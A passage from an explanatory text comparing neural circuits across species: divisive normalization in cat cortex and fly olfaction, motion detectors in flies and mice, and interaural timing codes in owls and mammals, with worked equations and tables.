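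Both results suggest that the suppression begins before the cortex. Some of it is present in the LGN, where a mask of 50% contrast typically raised the test contrast needed for a half-maximal response by a factor of 1.6. In the cortex the factor was about 3, so something must add to the suppression between the two. Freeman and colleagues proposed synaptic depression, the weakening of a synapse with use. LGN neurons aren't selective for orientation, so the test and the mask excite many of the same neurons. The mask would therefore weaken the synapses that carry the test signal into the cortex, and each LGN spike would have less effect there.

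A spike threshold could also enlarge a small effect. Suppose a mask reduces a cortical cell's drive from 10 to 8, and the cell responds only to the part above 6. The 20% reduction in drive then halves the cell's response, from 4 to 2. The lecture slides *V1 Computational Theory* list saturating inputs combined with a threshold as a candidate mechanism, along with synaptic depression and several kinds of inhibition.

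Drug experiments have given conflicting evidence about cortical inhibition. In 1987, Morrone and co-workers blocked GABA in a whole region of cortex and obtained evidence for it. Freeman and colleagues were wary of this result because such drugs disturb the cortex in many ways and can even provoke epileptic activity. Later, experimenters blocked GABA-A receptors in the primary visual cortex and found that contrast saturation and cross-orientation suppression both survived. If the suppression had depended on those receptors, it's hard to see how a side effect could have kept it intact. The comparison with the fly is imperfect, however, because Olsen and colleagues blocked GABA-B receptors as well. The fast masks and the adaptation experiment are therefore important, because they count against cortical inhibition whatever its chemistry.

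Researchers also used light to activate cortical neurons directly instead of showing the animal a mask at right angles. This suppressed responses less than a visual mask did, which again suggests that the cortex produces only a minor part of the effect.

Cortical inhibition does appear to suppress visual responses in some cases. If the experimenter shows the test to one eye and the mask to the other, prior adaptation to the mask nearly eliminates the suppression, and a GABA blocker greatly reduces it. Suppression by a pattern surrounding the test also looks cortical, because it starts later than cross-orientation suppression, depends on the orientation of the surrounding pattern, and weakens after adaptation.

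Ozeki (2009) found that recordings from inside cat neurons didn't show the pattern of inputs that ordinary lateral inhibition would produce. The proposed explanation is that cortical cells excite one another so strongly that only a matching response from inhibitory cells keeps the network stable. In such a network, extra drive to the inhibitory cells quiets the excitatory cells, and the inhibitory cells then lose much of their own excitation and can end up firing less than before. The surrounding pattern suppresses the cell largely by removing the amplification that its neighbours normally provide.

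### Dividing with a leaky membrane

Before these results, a leading candidate for the division itself was shunting inhibition, which opens channels in a neuron's membrane without pushing its voltage up or down. Ohm's law then does the arithmetic. The voltage change V that an input current I produces is:

V = I / g

where g is the membrane's conductance, or how easily current leaks through it. Doubling g halves the voltage change. The step from voltage to spikes is less straightforward, because spikes themselves briefly open many channels. Extra conductance divides the firing rate only when it fluctuates over time, as it would if the noisy activity of other neurons caused it.

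If normalization works by shunting, increasing contrast should make responses briefer as well as weaker. A leakier membrane responds faster, since its time constant is its capacitance divided by g. Recordings from the LGN show both changes, although these probably originate in the retina. The evidence from the cortex is mixed. The conductance of cortical cells rises with contrast, but it also depends on the orientation of the grating, whereas a pool of cells with every preference would raise it equally for all orientations.

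### Feedforward and feedback circuits

A circuit can take the activity in the denominator from its inputs (feedforward) or from its outputs (feedback). Algebra shows that a feedback circuit can follow the equation, even though the equation's denominator contains the inputs before division.

Suppose the circuit multiplies every cell's squared input by a shared gain g, and that the summed output S of all the cells lowers this gain:

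g = (γ − S) / σ²

If A is the sum of all the squared inputs, then S = gA. Substituting this gives:

g = γ / (σ² + A)

so each cell's response, its squared input times g, is exactly what the normalization equation requires. Take two cells with inputs of 20 and the same constants as before. A is 800, the gain settles at 100/900, or about 0.11, and each cell's response is 400 × 0.11, or about 44. The feedforward calculation gave the same number.

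Steady responses therefore can't distinguish feedforward from feedback normalization, but timing helps somewhat. Heeger's model used feedback, and the signal had to be averaged over time to prevent oscillations, so the model cells gave a burst of activity before normalization took full effect. Real simple cells do the same, but a burst isn't a reliable sign of feedback. Olsen and colleagues saw the fly's responses to weak private odours become more transient as they added more of the public odour, and the fly's circuit may well be feedforward. They attributed the change to how quickly a strong odour recruits the receptor neurons, and therefore the inhibition. The delay of suppression is more informative. Cross-orientation suppression arrives in the cortex almost as soon as the response to the test, which leaves little time for feedback, whereas suppression from the surrounding area arrives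 later.

### Light adaptation within a single cell

The eye has to work in light that is about ten billion times brighter on a sunny day than on an overcast night. The pupil and the division of labour between rods and cones cover part of this range, and adaptation to the background light covers the rest. In turtle cones, the normalization equation fits the adapted responses well with an exponent of 1 and the background light in place of M.

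With γ at 100 and σ at 10, a spot of intensity 200 on a background of 100 gives a response of about 65. In light ten times as bright, a spot of 2,000 on a background of 1,000 gives about 66. The cone's response depends mainly on the ratio between the spot and its background, which stays the same when the light gets brighter.

Much of this adaptation takes place inside individual photoreceptors, where the response is divided according to the cell's own recent exposure to light rather than the activity of a population of cells. Light adaptation in a single cone therefore obeys the equation but is not divisive normalization as defined here. Widening the definition to cover any division by a background level would make the claim that normalization occurs throughout the nervous system easier to satisfy and less surprising.

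A later stage of visual processing does meet the narrower definition. The retina's output neurons and those in the LGN also have their responses divided by an amount that depends on contrast over a wider region. Their responses to a large grating level off as its contrast rises, but their responses to a small one don't, even though the small grating often makes them fire faster. The levelling off therefore comes from contrast in the surrounding region, which a small grating leaves blank, and not from a limit on firing rate.

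### Later findings in flies

Normalization in insects extends beyond the antennal lobe. In 1983 Werner Reichardt, Tomaso Poggio and Klaus Hausen proposed a divisive circuit for housefly vision, with feedforward shunting inhibition, to explain how responses could stay much the same when stimulus size changed. In the fruit fly, projection neurons carry smell signals to the calyx, the input region of the mushroom body, where they contact neurons called Kenyon cells. Each Kenyon cell responds to few odours, which probably makes similar odours easier to tell apart. Prisco, Deimel and colleagues (2021), in *The anterior paired lateral neuron normalizes odour-evoked activity in the Drosophila mushroom*, traced a second round of normalization in the calyx to a single inhibitory neuron. Lazar, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling and characterization of pure and odorant mixture processing in the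 Drosophila*, include divisive normalization in their model of how the calyx handles single odours and mixtures.

The fly also adjusts its sensitivity through slow adaptation. *Slow presynaptic mechanisms that mediate adaptation in the olfactory pathway of Drosophila* reports that the synapses onto projection neurons weaken slowly, at a rate that reflects the mean and variability of recent odour signals. Interfering with GABA does not change this adaptation. The study presents it as a complement to normalization because it depends on past activity in a projection neuron's own inputs, not on activity across the antennal lobe. *Short-Term Plasticity Regulates Both Divisive Normalization and Adaptive Responses in Drosophila Olfactory* links the two more closely, as its title indicates.

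These findings complicate the contrast between normalization by inhibition in the fly and by synaptic depression in the cat. Depression occurs in both animals. In the fly, it helps the response to a single odour level off, which corresponds to the term Iⁿ in the denominator, while GABA supplies the term Mⁿ. In the cat, depression might contribute to both terms, because the test and the mask share synapses. Depression couldn't contribute to Mⁿ in Olsen and colleagues' experiment, because the private and public odours excited different receptor neurons, so the mask didn't activate the synapses that carried the test signal.

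There is therefore good evidence that suppression by a mask works through different mechanisms in the two animals (step 2 of the argument about silicon), because blocking GABA removes the effect in the fly, while blocking GABA-A receptors leaves it intact in the cortex. The two animals may have more in common in how the response to a single stimulus levels off. The equation treats the two effects as parts of one operation, but an evolutionary biologist comparing the species would have to examine them separately.

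## Motion detection in the fly and the mammalian retina

A single light receptor can't signal which way something is moving, because a spot causes the same change in brightness whether it crosses from the left or the right. To find the direction, a nervous system has to compare signals from at least two neighbouring points over time. A circuit that does this is called an elementary motion detector. It usually relies on coincidence detection, and researchers have traced such circuits cell by cell in fruit flies and mice.

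### Two designs for a motion detector

In 1956 Bernhard Hassenstein and Werner Reichardt proposed a detector to explain how a tethered beetle, walking on a ball, responded to moving patterns. The detector has two inputs, A on the left and B on the right. One half delays the signal from A and multiplies it by the current signal from B. The other, mirror-image half delays the signal from B and multiplies it by the current signal from A. The detector then subtracts the second product from the first.

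Suppose a spot takes one time step to travel from A to B, and the delay is also one step. Each input is 1 while the spot is on it and 0 otherwise. If the spot moves right, it reaches A at step 1 and B at step 2. The delayed signal from A also arrives at step 2, so the first product is 1. The delayed signal from B arrives at step 3, when the input at A is 0 again, so the second product is 0 and the output is +1. If the spot moves left, the first product is 0 and the second is 1, so the output is −1.

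Adding the two signals would not reveal the direction of motion, because their total over time is the same in both directions. The subtraction removes responses that do not depend on direction. For example, a steady light on both points produces 1 in each half, and the two cancel.

Horace Barlow and William Levick proposed another design in 1965, based on recordings from the rabbit's retina. In the Barlow–Levick detector, input A excites the cell, and a delayed signal from the neighbouring input B can veto the excitation. When the spot moves right, A excites the cell at step 1, and the veto arrives too late, at step 3. When the spot moves left, it reaches B at step 1, so the veto arrives at step 2, just as the spot reaches A, and the cell stays silent.

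| Stimulus | Hassenstein–Reichardt output | Barlow–Levick output |
|---|---|---|
| Spot moves from A to B | +1 | 1 |
| Spot moves from B to A | −1 | 0 |
| Brief flash on A alone | 0 | 1 |
| Brief flash on A and B together | 0 | 1 |

Both detectors distinguish left from right, but the Barlow–Levick detector also responds to flashes that don't move.

### Responses to drifting stripes

Experimenters often test motion vision with a drifting grating whose brightness varies as a sine wave. Let λ be the width of one cycle, in degrees of visual angle, and Δφ the angle between the detector's two inputs. A grating drifting at speed v makes each input flicker v/λ times a second. This rate is the temporal frequency, and multiplying it by 2π gives ω.

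The signal at one input lags the signal at the other by a phase of 2πΔφ/λ. A realistic detector replaces the pure delay with a sluggish filter that has a time constant τ. The filter divides the size of the flicker by √(1 + ω²τ²) and adds a lag of its own, an angle θ whose tangent is ωτ. The average product of two sine waves depends on the cosine of the phase difference between them. One half of the Hassenstein–Reichardt detector therefore contributes cos(2πΔφ/λ − θ) and the other cos(2πΔφ/λ + θ). Subtracting the second from the first gives 2 sin(2πΔφ/λ) sin θ, and the mean response is:

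R ∝ m² · sin(2πΔφ/λ) · ωτ / (1 + ω²τ²)

Here m is the size of the variation in brightness. The drift speed affects the response only through ω. The last factor peaks when ωτ = 1, at a temporal frequency of 1/(2πτ), whatever the stripe width. If τ is 45 milliseconds, the peak is at about 3.5 cycles per second. Doubling the stripe width doubles the speed that produces the largest response, so the detector is tuned to temporal frequency rather than speed.

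*Miniature brain encodes optomotor response behavior in tiny thrips* (Urca and Lehmann, 2026) reports this pattern in thrips, which are a millimetre long and have only about 60 facets in each eye. Thrips walk in circles when a striped drum turns around them, and the experimenters measured how fast the insects circled.

| Width of one cycle | Speed with the strongest response | Speed divided by width |
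|---|---|---|
| 45° | 150° per second | 3.3 per second |
| 60° | 215° per second | 3.6 per second |
| 90° | 296° per second | 3.3 per second |
| 120° | 419° per second | 3.5 per second |

The best speed nearly triples while the best temporal frequency hardly changes. *Neuronal representation of visual motion and orientation in the fly medulla* reports that neurons that respond to motion across much of a blowfly's visual field are also tuned to a fixed temporal frequency, 2 to 5 cycles per second during steady motion.

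The equation also implies that the detector does not reliably measure velocity. Doubling m quadruples the response, so a high-contrast pattern produces a stronger signal than a faint one moving at the same speed. When λ is between one and two times Δφ, the sine factor is negative, so the detector signals motion in the wrong direction.

A fixed best temporal frequency is evidence for the subtraction, because one half of the detector alone, with a pure delay, would respond best at a fixed speed. But experiments with gratings can't show which of the two designs an animal uses, because both predict the same responses to smooth motion.

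### T4 and T5 cells in the fly

The fruit fly has about 750 facets in each eye, and neighbouring facets point about 5° apart. In the optic lobe behind the eye, signals pass through columns of neurons that preserve the layout of the facets. The circuit splits these signals into an ON pathway, which carries increases in brightness, and an OFF pathway, which carries decreases. The ON pathway leads to T4 cells, which respond to moving bright edges, and the OFF pathway leads to T5 cells, which respond to moving dark edges. Each type has four subtypes, for upward, downward, forward and backward motion. T4 and T5 cells are the most numerous cell types in the fly's brain, with about 6,000 in each optic lobe, as Drummond, Zhao and Borst (2026) report in *Population morphology implies a common developmental blueprint for Drosophila motion detectors*.

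Recordings have found no direction selectivity in the columnar neurons that supply T4 and T5, so the computation must happen in the T4 and T5 cells themselves. *How Flies See Motion* (Borst and Groschner, 2023) reviews experiments that block these cells. Without T4 and T5, the large neurons that collect their signals stop responding to motion, and tethered flies no longer turn to follow moving surroundings. Blocking T4 alone removes the responses to bright edges, and blocking T5 alone removes the responses to dark ones.

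In *A common directional tuning mechanism of Drosophila motion-sensing neurons*, Haag, Mishra and Borst (2017) tested which design the cells use by stimulating one column and then its neighbour, and comparing the response to the pair with the sum of the responses to each spot alone. A Hassenstein–Reichardt detector should respond more than the sum when the spots follow the preferred direction, while a Barlow–Levick detector should respond less than the sum when they follow the opposite, or null, direction. All four subtypes of both T4 and T5 showed both effects, with enhancement on the side where preferred motion enters the cell's field of view and suppression on the other side.

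Earlier studies disagreed, and one attributed direction selectivity mainly to enhancement. Stimulus size affects the result. With spots 5° across, T5 cells showed suppression and little or no enhancement. With 8° spots, they showed both. The cells therefore seem to combine the two designs in a three-input detector, which multiplies the central signal by a delayed signal from one side and divides it by a delayed signal from the other.

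The wiring fits this arrangement. A T4 cell's dendrite, the branch that receives its inputs, spans several columns, with its tips pointing towards the side from which preferred motion arrives. Mi9 neurons contact the tips, Mi1 and Tm3 contact the middle, and Mi4, C3 and CT1 contact the base. Mi1 and Tm3 respond quickly, while Mi9 and Mi4 respond slowly, which supplies the delays. All four T4 subtypes have the same layout, rotated to match their preferred directions.

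This account owes a lot to connectomes, which are wiring diagrams reconstructed from electron-microscope images. *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system* (2025), which maps the fly's whole visual system, credits earlier maps of small parts of it with launching a decade of experiments on T4 and T5. Newer maps have complicated this account. *Eye structure shapes neuron function in Drosophila motion vision* (2025) links the preferred directions of T4 cells to the eye's hexagonal grid of facets. These directions shift across the visual field, so the four directions are only approximate. *Polyadic synapses introduce unique wiring architectures in T5 cells of Drosophila* (2025) examines synapses at which one release site contacts several receiving sites. These synapses are common in the fly's optic lobe, but nobody knows what they contribute to its visual circuits.

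### Multiplying by releasing inhibition

It isn't obvious how a cell membrane could multiply signals. *A biophysical account of multiplication by a single neuron* (Groschner, Malis and colleagues, 2022) explains how T4 cells do it, using voltage recordings from these cells and five types of input neuron.

Mi9 is active in the dark and releases glutamate. In T4 cells, glutamate opens GluClα chloride channels, producing shunting inhibition that weakens excitation. When a bright edge moves in the preferred direction, it reaches Mi9's part of the visual field first and silences Mi9. The channels close, the membrane becomes less leaky, and the excitation that soon arrives from Mi1 and Tm3 has a larger effect.

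Groschner and colleagues modelled the T4 cell's voltage as an average of the voltages towards which its open channels pull it, each weighted by the conductance g of those channels:

V = (g₁E₁ + g₂E₂ + g₃E₃ + …) / (g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + …)

E is −71 millivolts for the glutamate channels, −21 for the excitatory channels and −65 for the background leak. To illustrate with round numbers, suppose the leak has a conductance of 0.5, the glutamate channels have a conductance of 1 in the dark, and excitation adds 0.5.

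| Condition | Voltage | Rise from the dark level |
|---|---|---|
| Dark | −69 mV | 0 |
| Glutamate channels close | −65 mV | 4 mV |
| Excitation arrives | −57 mV | 12 mV |
| Both at once | −43 mV | 26 mV |

Together the two changes raise the voltage by 26 millivolts, although their separate effects add up to only 16. Like multiplication, this gives a disproportionately large response when the two signals coincide, though the result is not an exact product. The effect needs no threshold or other special property of the membrane.

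The recordings support the model. When a bright edge moved in the preferred direction, a T4 cell's electrical resistance peaked at about 147% of its starting value just before the voltage rose. Bright edges moving the other way, and dark edges moving either way, caused no peak. When the experimenters genetically suppressed GluClα, the peak disappeared and the cells became less selective. For motion 60° away from the preferred direction, a normal cell's response was 73% of its maximum, but with GluClα suppressed it was 90%. So the channel sharpens the cell's tuning mainly by reducing responses to other directions, rather than by boosting the response to the preferred one.

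Flies with the GluClα channel suppressed also turned too strongly in response to moving bright edges, but normally in response to dark ones. They failed to keep a dark bar in front of them when their own walking controlled its position. The experimenters had suppressed the channel in both T4 and T5 cells, but T5 cells have it only at their output ends. The problem with bright edges therefore probably came from the dendrites of T4 cells, where the proposed multiplication would take place.

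T5 cells must enhance their responses in another way. Their inputs on the preferred side and in the middle all excite them and respond to darkening, so a dark edge can't release a T5 cell from inhibition the way a bright edge releases a T4 cell. Borst and Groschner list the T5 mechanism as an open question. T4 and T5 cells develop from common progenitor cells in the same brain, yet they seem to perform the same operation through different mechanisms.

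The fly carries out the subtraction one stage later. The axons of T4 and T5 end in four layers, one for each direction, and excite large neurons called tangential cells. They also excite lobula plate intrinsic (LPi) cells, which inhibit tangential cells in the neighbouring layer, where cells prefer the opposite direction. When experimenters silenced LPi cells, tangential cells still responded to preferred motion but lost their negative response to null motion. The fly computes each direction once and uses the result both as excitation and, with its sign reversed, as inhibition, whereas Hassenstein and Reichardt's model computes each direction twice, once for each detector that needs it.

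The subtraction helps the tangential cells distinguish patterns of motion across the whole visual field. When a fly moves forward, the scene expands, so different parts of the field move in opposite directions. The effects of these motions cancel in a normal tangential cell, but a cell without LPi input also responds to the expansion. The fly doesn't need the subtraction to tell left from right, because T4 and T5 cells are already highly selective for direction.

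### Starburst cells in the mouse retina

In the mammalian retina, starburst amacrine cells do much of the motion detection. Their dendrites radiate from the cell body. Bipolar cells, which carry signals from the light receptors, excite them mainly along the inner two thirds of each dendrite, and starburst cells release their own transmitters from the outer part. Each dendrite responds more strongly to a stimulus moving outwards, from the cell body to the tip, than to one moving inwards. One starburst cell therefore has branches tuned to many directions, whereas a T4 cell is tuned to one.

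The dendrites pass this information to direction-selective ganglion cells, whose axons carry it to the brain. A ganglion cell that responds to rightward motion receives most of its inhibition from starburst dendrites that point left. Leftward motion makes those dendrites release a lot of GABA, which suppresses the ganglion cell. Rightward motion makes them release less, so the ganglion cell can fire.

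Starburst cells are essential for direction selectivity. When experimenters destroyed them in mice and rabbits, the ganglion cells lost this selectivity and the animals lost the reflex by which their eyes follow moving surroundings (*Two mechanisms for direction selectivity in a model of the primate starburst amacrine cell*). The uneven wiring matters too. *Activity-dependent development of synaptic circuits mediates direction selectivity in an axis-specific manner* (2025) studied mice whose retinas lacked normal spontaneous activity early in development. Ganglion cells tuned to horizontal motion had fewer connections from the starburst dendrites that should inhibit them, and in a model the changes in their inputs were enough to explain their weaker tuning. Cells tuned to vertical motion kept their uneven inhibition and their tuning.

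It is less clear why a starburst dendrite favours outward motion. *Analogous Convergence of Sustained and Transient Inputs* sorts the proposals into four groups. Two involve inhibition, through either its wiring between starburst cells or its different effects along a dendrite. The other two involve excitation, through either wiring or the dendrite's electrical properties.

The space-time wiring proposal for excitation would make the mouse most like the fly. In this proposal, bipolar cells with long-lasting responses contact the dendrite near the cell body, and those with brief responses contact it farther out. As an example, the near input could last three time steps and the far input one, with a spot taking one step to move between them. If the spot moves outwards, the far signal arrives while the near one is still active, and their sum reaches 2. If it moves inwards, the far signal ends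 before the near one begins, and the sum never exceeds 1. The total input is 4 in both cases, so the dendrite would need a threshold or some other nonlinear operation to turn the higher peak into a stronger output.

*Spatiotemporal properties of glutamate input support direction selectivity* (Srivastava, de Rosenroll and colleagues, 2022) provides evidence for this idea in mice. But differently timed inputs need not be the whole explanation. *Heterogeneous presynaptic receptive fields contribute to directional tuning in starburst amacrine cells* (2023) notes that inhibition between neighbouring starburst cells also strengthens direction selectivity, as does feedback from starburst cells to the bipolar cells that excite them. These mechanisms can work together, so evidence for one doesn't rule out the others.

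### Three parallels

*Common circuit design in fly and mammalian motion vision* (Borst and Helmstaedter, 2015) describes three similarities between the circuits. Both animals process motion in separate ON and OFF pathways. Each pathway detects motion by correlating signals with different timing. The two pathways then converge at the next synapse onto four groups of neurons, one for each of four directions 90 degrees apart, and these neurons respond to both ON and OFF edges.

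The first parallel is secure, because physiologists have known about ON and OFF bipolar cells in the mammalian retina for decades and blocking experiments in flies confirm the split there. The second is the most important for a shared computation but the least certain in the mouse, because it depends on how much differently timed inputs contribute to the starburst cell's tuning. The third describes one prominent class of ganglion cell, but mammals also have direction-selective ganglion cells that respond only to ON edges.

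In the Max Planck Society's *Surprising similarity in fly and mouse motion vision*, Borst says he and Helmstaedter assume that the circuit is the best possible way for neurons to compute direction, with the fewest cells and the greatest energy efficiency. As with lateral inhibition, the similarities alone can't prove this. They might also reflect inheritance from a common ancestor.

### Light and dark edges in natural scenes

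Separate ON and OFF pathways may help because light and dark are distributed asymmetrically in natural scenes. The Hassenstein–Reichardt detector can't use this asymmetry, because it multiplies only two signals. If light is +1 and dark is −1, swapping light and dark throughout an image leaves every product of two signals unchanged but reverses the sign of every product of three. A comparison of three points in space and time can therefore distinguish moving light edges from moving dark ones. In simulations with natural images, adding some of these triple comparisons to the pairwise ones improved estimates of speed.

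Experimenters tested whether flies use triple correlations to detect motion by showing them flickering patterns that contained these correlations but, on average, no pairwise ones. The Hassenstein–Reichardt model predicts no response to such patterns, but flies walking on a ball turned with them. Their responses approached 20% of those to pairwise patterns, and swapping light and dark made them turn the other way. Blocking the neurons that feed the ON and OFF pathways changed the responses, and the changes closely predicted how well each group of flies responded to light edges compared with dark ones.

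People also see motion in such patterns. To test whether human vision treats moving light and dark edges separately, the experimenters showed seven people a display in which all the light edges moved one way and all the dark edges the other. Scalp electrodes then recorded their responses as the display alternated with its mirror image. The version people had viewed before the test affected the response in opposite ways, so some neurons must respond differently to the two kinds of edge. In a separate experiment, looking at moving light edges reversed the direction people saw in one of the triple-correlation patterns, but looking at moving dark edges did not.

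The human evidence is more limited because only one type of pattern reversed, and scalp recordings can't show which cells are responsible or whether they are in the retina or the brain. The results indicate that flies and people use some of the same information about motion, but not that they extract it with similar circuits.

Later work suggests why this information is useful. Using models, Fitzgerald and Clark (2015), in *Nonlinear circuits for naturalistic visual motion estimation*, found that separate ON and OFF channels can improve motion estimates by accounting for the asymmetry between light and dark. Chen, Mandel and colleagues (2019), in *Asymmetric ON-OFF processing of visual motion cancels variability*, studied how flies combine the two kinds of correlation. As their title indicates, treating light and dark differently cancels some of the error that natural scenes introduce.

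### Where the two systems match on Marr's levels

At Marr's computational level, the fly and the mouse compute much the same thing, the direction of local motion, separately for light and dark edges. They use it for partly the same purposes. Both stabilise themselves against a moving scene, the fly by turning its body and the mouse by moving its eyes. But the fly soon pools its signals over a large area and sends them to neurons that control its steering, while the mouse's retina sends signals about small areas to the brain, which combines them with other information.

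Whether the fly and the mouse use the same algorithm depends on how much detail the description includes. Both animals seem to compare neighbouring points through channels with different timing, and both suppress responses to motion in the null direction, but the order of the steps differs. In a T4 cell, the inputs that enhance and suppress the response are not direction-selective. A mouse ganglion cell receives inhibition that is already direction-selective, because starburst dendrites have computed the direction. In this respect, the ganglion cell is more like the fly's tangential cell than like T4. It also differs from the original Barlow–Levick design, in which the inhibition is a delayed signal that is not itself direction-selective.

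As with exaggerated edges, different algorithms can produce the same response. Vision scientists often describe motion detection in primates with the motion energy model, which applies filters tuned to moving patterns, squares their outputs and adds them. In some forms it is mathematically equivalent to the Hassenstein–Reichardt detector, but its intermediate steps differ. An experimenter has to record from cells inside the circuit to tell the two apart.

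The clearest differences between the two circuits are physical. The mouse computes the direction of motion within the eye, and the fly does so in the optic lobe behind it. GABA contributes to suppression in both animals, but glutamate also inhibits the fly's T4 cells, which multiply their inputs when that inhibition is lifted. In the mouse, glutamate from bipolar cells excites the starburst cells.

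## Timing differences between the ears in owls, mammals and a fly

An animal with two ears can find the direction of a sound by comparing when it reaches each ear, just as a motion detector compares signals from two points. If a sound travels an extra 5 centimetres to reach the far ear, then at 340 metres per second it arrives there about 147 microseconds late. This delay, called the interaural time difference, is zero for a sound straight ahead and largest for a sound directly to one side. The maximum depends mainly on head size, and is about 120 microseconds in a gerbil, 500 in a rhesus macaque and 690 in a human.

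These differences are shorter than a single spike, yet animals can use them. Lesica, Lingner and Grothe (2010), in *Population Coding of Interaural Time Differences in Gerbils and Barn Owls*, trained gerbils to run for food to whichever of two loudspeakers had played a burst of low-pitched noise. The median gerbil could do this when the loudspeakers were 14° apart, which changes the time difference by about 21 microseconds. Human thresholds are similar.

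The head blocks high-pitched sounds and makes them quieter at the far ear, which provides another cue. Low-pitched sounds bend around the head, so timing matters more for them. Neurons near the ear preserve the timing by firing at a particular point in the sound wave's cycle, which is called phase-locking.

### Jeffress's delay lines

In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed a circuit that could turn these time differences into a map. Each cell in a row receives signals from both ears and fires most when they arrive together. The axons from the two ears differ in length from cell to cell, so they act as delay lines. If the sound reaches the ears at times t_L and t_R, and the signals then take d_L and d_R to travel to a cell, they coincide when:

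t_L + d_L = t_R + d_R

or, rearranged:

t_L − t_R = d_R − d_L

So the cell responds best when the difference between its two internal delays makes up for the difference between the ears. Take five cells with these delays, in microseconds:

| Cell | Delay from left ear | Delay from right ear | Right ear's lead that excites the cell most |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 0 | −200 |
| B | 150 | 50 | −100 |
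| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 50 | 150 | 100 |
| E | 0 | 200 | 200 |

A sound that reaches the right ear 100 microseconds early excites cell D most, and a sound straight ahead excites cell C most. The most active cell therefore indicates the sound's direction, an arrangement called a place code.

Each cell in Jeffress's circuit resembles one half of a Hassenstein–Reichardt motion detector, but the circuit has many different delays and signals direction by which cell is most active rather than by the size of one output.

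The barn owl's brain fits this scheme well. The coincidence detectors lie in the nucleus laminaris, part of the brainstem, where Catherine Carr and Masakazu Konishi described the circuit in 1990. Anatomists have found delay lines there, apparently a full set for each band of sound frequencies. Farther along the pathway, in the midbrain, physiologists have found sharply tuned cells that form a map of horizontal space. *A novel concept for dynamic adjustment of auditory space* lists birds and crocodiles as animals in which there is evidence for a place code.

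### Two broad channels in mammals

For decades most researchers assumed that mammals used Jeffress's scheme too. The mammalian coincidence detectors lie in the medial superior olive, also in the brainstem. Anatomists found some signs of delay lines there, but these don't seem to account for the delays physiologists measure, and there is little evidence of a map.

Recordings from 520 neurons in the guinea pig's midbrain suggested an alternative. Most of the cells responded best when the sound reached the opposite ear first, by about 150 to 300 microseconds. The experimenters estimated that the largest difference a guinea pig experiences is about 150 microseconds, so many cells seemed to respond best to delays that never occur, which would make them useless in a place code.

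They make sense if the brain uses the slope of a cell's response curve instead of its peak. Suppose that a cell's firing rate follows a cosine:

r = 50 × [1 + cos 2πf(x − b)]

Here f is the sound's frequency, x is the time difference and b is the time difference at which the cell fires most. At 500 cycles per second, a cell with b = 0 fires 100 times a second for a sound straight ahead (x = 0) and 98 times when x is 100 microseconds. A cell with b = 250 microseconds goes from 85 to 95. In the guinea pig, the response curves were indeed steepest near a time difference of zero, whatever frequency the cell responded to most.

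In the two-channel scheme, the brain compares the total activity of such cells on its two sides. With the same formula, a sound straight ahead makes both channels fire at 85. If the sound reaches the right ear 100 microseconds before the left, the left side of the brain fires at 95 and the right side at 73. A single channel couldn't distinguish a change of direction from a change of loudness, but with two channels, a quieter sound that halved both rates would leave their ratio the same.

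Harper, Scott and colleagues (2014), in *The Neural Code for Auditory Space Depends on Sound Frequency*, put the guinea pig's largest time difference at 245 to 330 microseconds, about twice the earlier figure, which weakens the evidence from that animal. On that estimate, many of the peaks thought to lie outside the animal's normal range fall within it. The steep slopes near zero remain, and most cells tuned to very low frequencies still prefer delays outside the range.

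Damage to one side of the midbrain seems to impair localization only on the opposite side of space. If the brain located sounds by comparing the two sides, the damage should impair localization everywhere. However, the animals heard sounds with a wide range of frequencies, so they may have used loudness or other cues instead of timing.

### Does it matter which cell fired?

Lesica and colleagues tested the two codes by measuring how much information remains when spikes are counted without regard to which cell produced them. Suppose three cells are each tuned to a different direction, and each fires 80 times a second for its own direction and 10 times for the other two. Their total is 100 for all three directions, so it can't be used to tell them apart. If instead all three cells fire faster as the sound moves to the right, the total is a good indicator of direction.

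They recorded from 112 gerbil neurons on one side of the midbrain and analysed existing recordings from 58 barn owl neurons. A computer program then tried to identify which of nine time differences had produced a given response. One version used each cell's firing rate, and the other used only the sum of the rates. For the gerbil, both versions approached perfect accuracy as more cells were added. For the owl, the first version did too, but the second got worse with each additional cell.

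This is strong evidence that the two populations represent direction differently, but it does not show how the animals' brains use the information. A program can compute a sum from the gerbil cells' responses even if no neuron in the gerbil computes it. The comparison also has two confounds. The owl recordings came from a different part of the midbrain, where the map is especially clear. The owls also heard noise at 2,000 to 9,000 cycles per second, while most of the gerbil cells preferred much lower frequencies.

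Experiments on people offer some support for two channels. After a long sound from far to one side, listeners hear a later sound as shifted away from it. Grothe and Pecka (2014), in *The natural history of sound localization in mammals*, explain this as fatigue in the more active channel. For example, if the first sound lowers one channel's response to a sound straight ahead from 85 to 75, the other channel responds more strongly and the sound seems to come from the other side. But a place code could produce a similar shift if fatigue weakened the cells tuned to directions near the first sound. Salminen, Jones and colleagues (2018), in *A common periodic representation of interaural time differences in mammalian cortex*, say that recordings from small mammals poorly match models of human hearing.

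### Head size, frequency and the best code

Nicol Harper and David McAlpine offered a single explanation for both codes in *Optimal neural population coding of an auditory spatial cue* (2004). They assumed that an animal should represent the time differences it normally encounters as accurately as possible, and adjusted the preferred delays of model neurons to minimize the error. The best delays depended on head size and sound frequency.

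The cosine formula shows why. At 6,000 cycles per second, a cell that prefers a time difference of zero drops from 100 spikes a second to 53 when the difference reaches 40 microseconds. Curves this narrow are steep close to their peaks, so cells with peaks spread across the animal's range can cover it accurately. At 500 cycles per second, the curves are 12 times as wide. The time differences available to an animal with a small head then cover only a small part of each curve, and the steepest part can fall near the middle of the animal's range only if the peak is outside that range.

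The model's prediction depends on the largest time difference between the ears as a fraction of the sound's cycle. Below about 0.12, it predicts two groups of cells tuned outside the range of possible differences. Between about 0.12 and 0.5, it predicts first a group tuned to the midline and then, at somewhat higher frequencies, two groups tuned inside the range. Above about 0.5, it predicts an even spread, as in Jeffress's scheme.

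Harper and colleagues tested these predictions in five mammals. For each they found the frequency at which the fraction reaches 0.12, then counted how many of the preferred delays below that frequency lay outside the animal's range:

| Animal | Largest time difference (microseconds) | Frequency limit (cycles per second) | Preferred delays outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo rat | 105 | 1,143 | 48 of 56 |
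| Gerbil | 120 | 1,000 | 28 of 34 |
| Guinea pig | 245–330 | 369 | 69 of 94 |
| Cat | 250–325 | 387 | 29 of 40 |
| Macaque | 470–575 | 209 | 51 of 78 |

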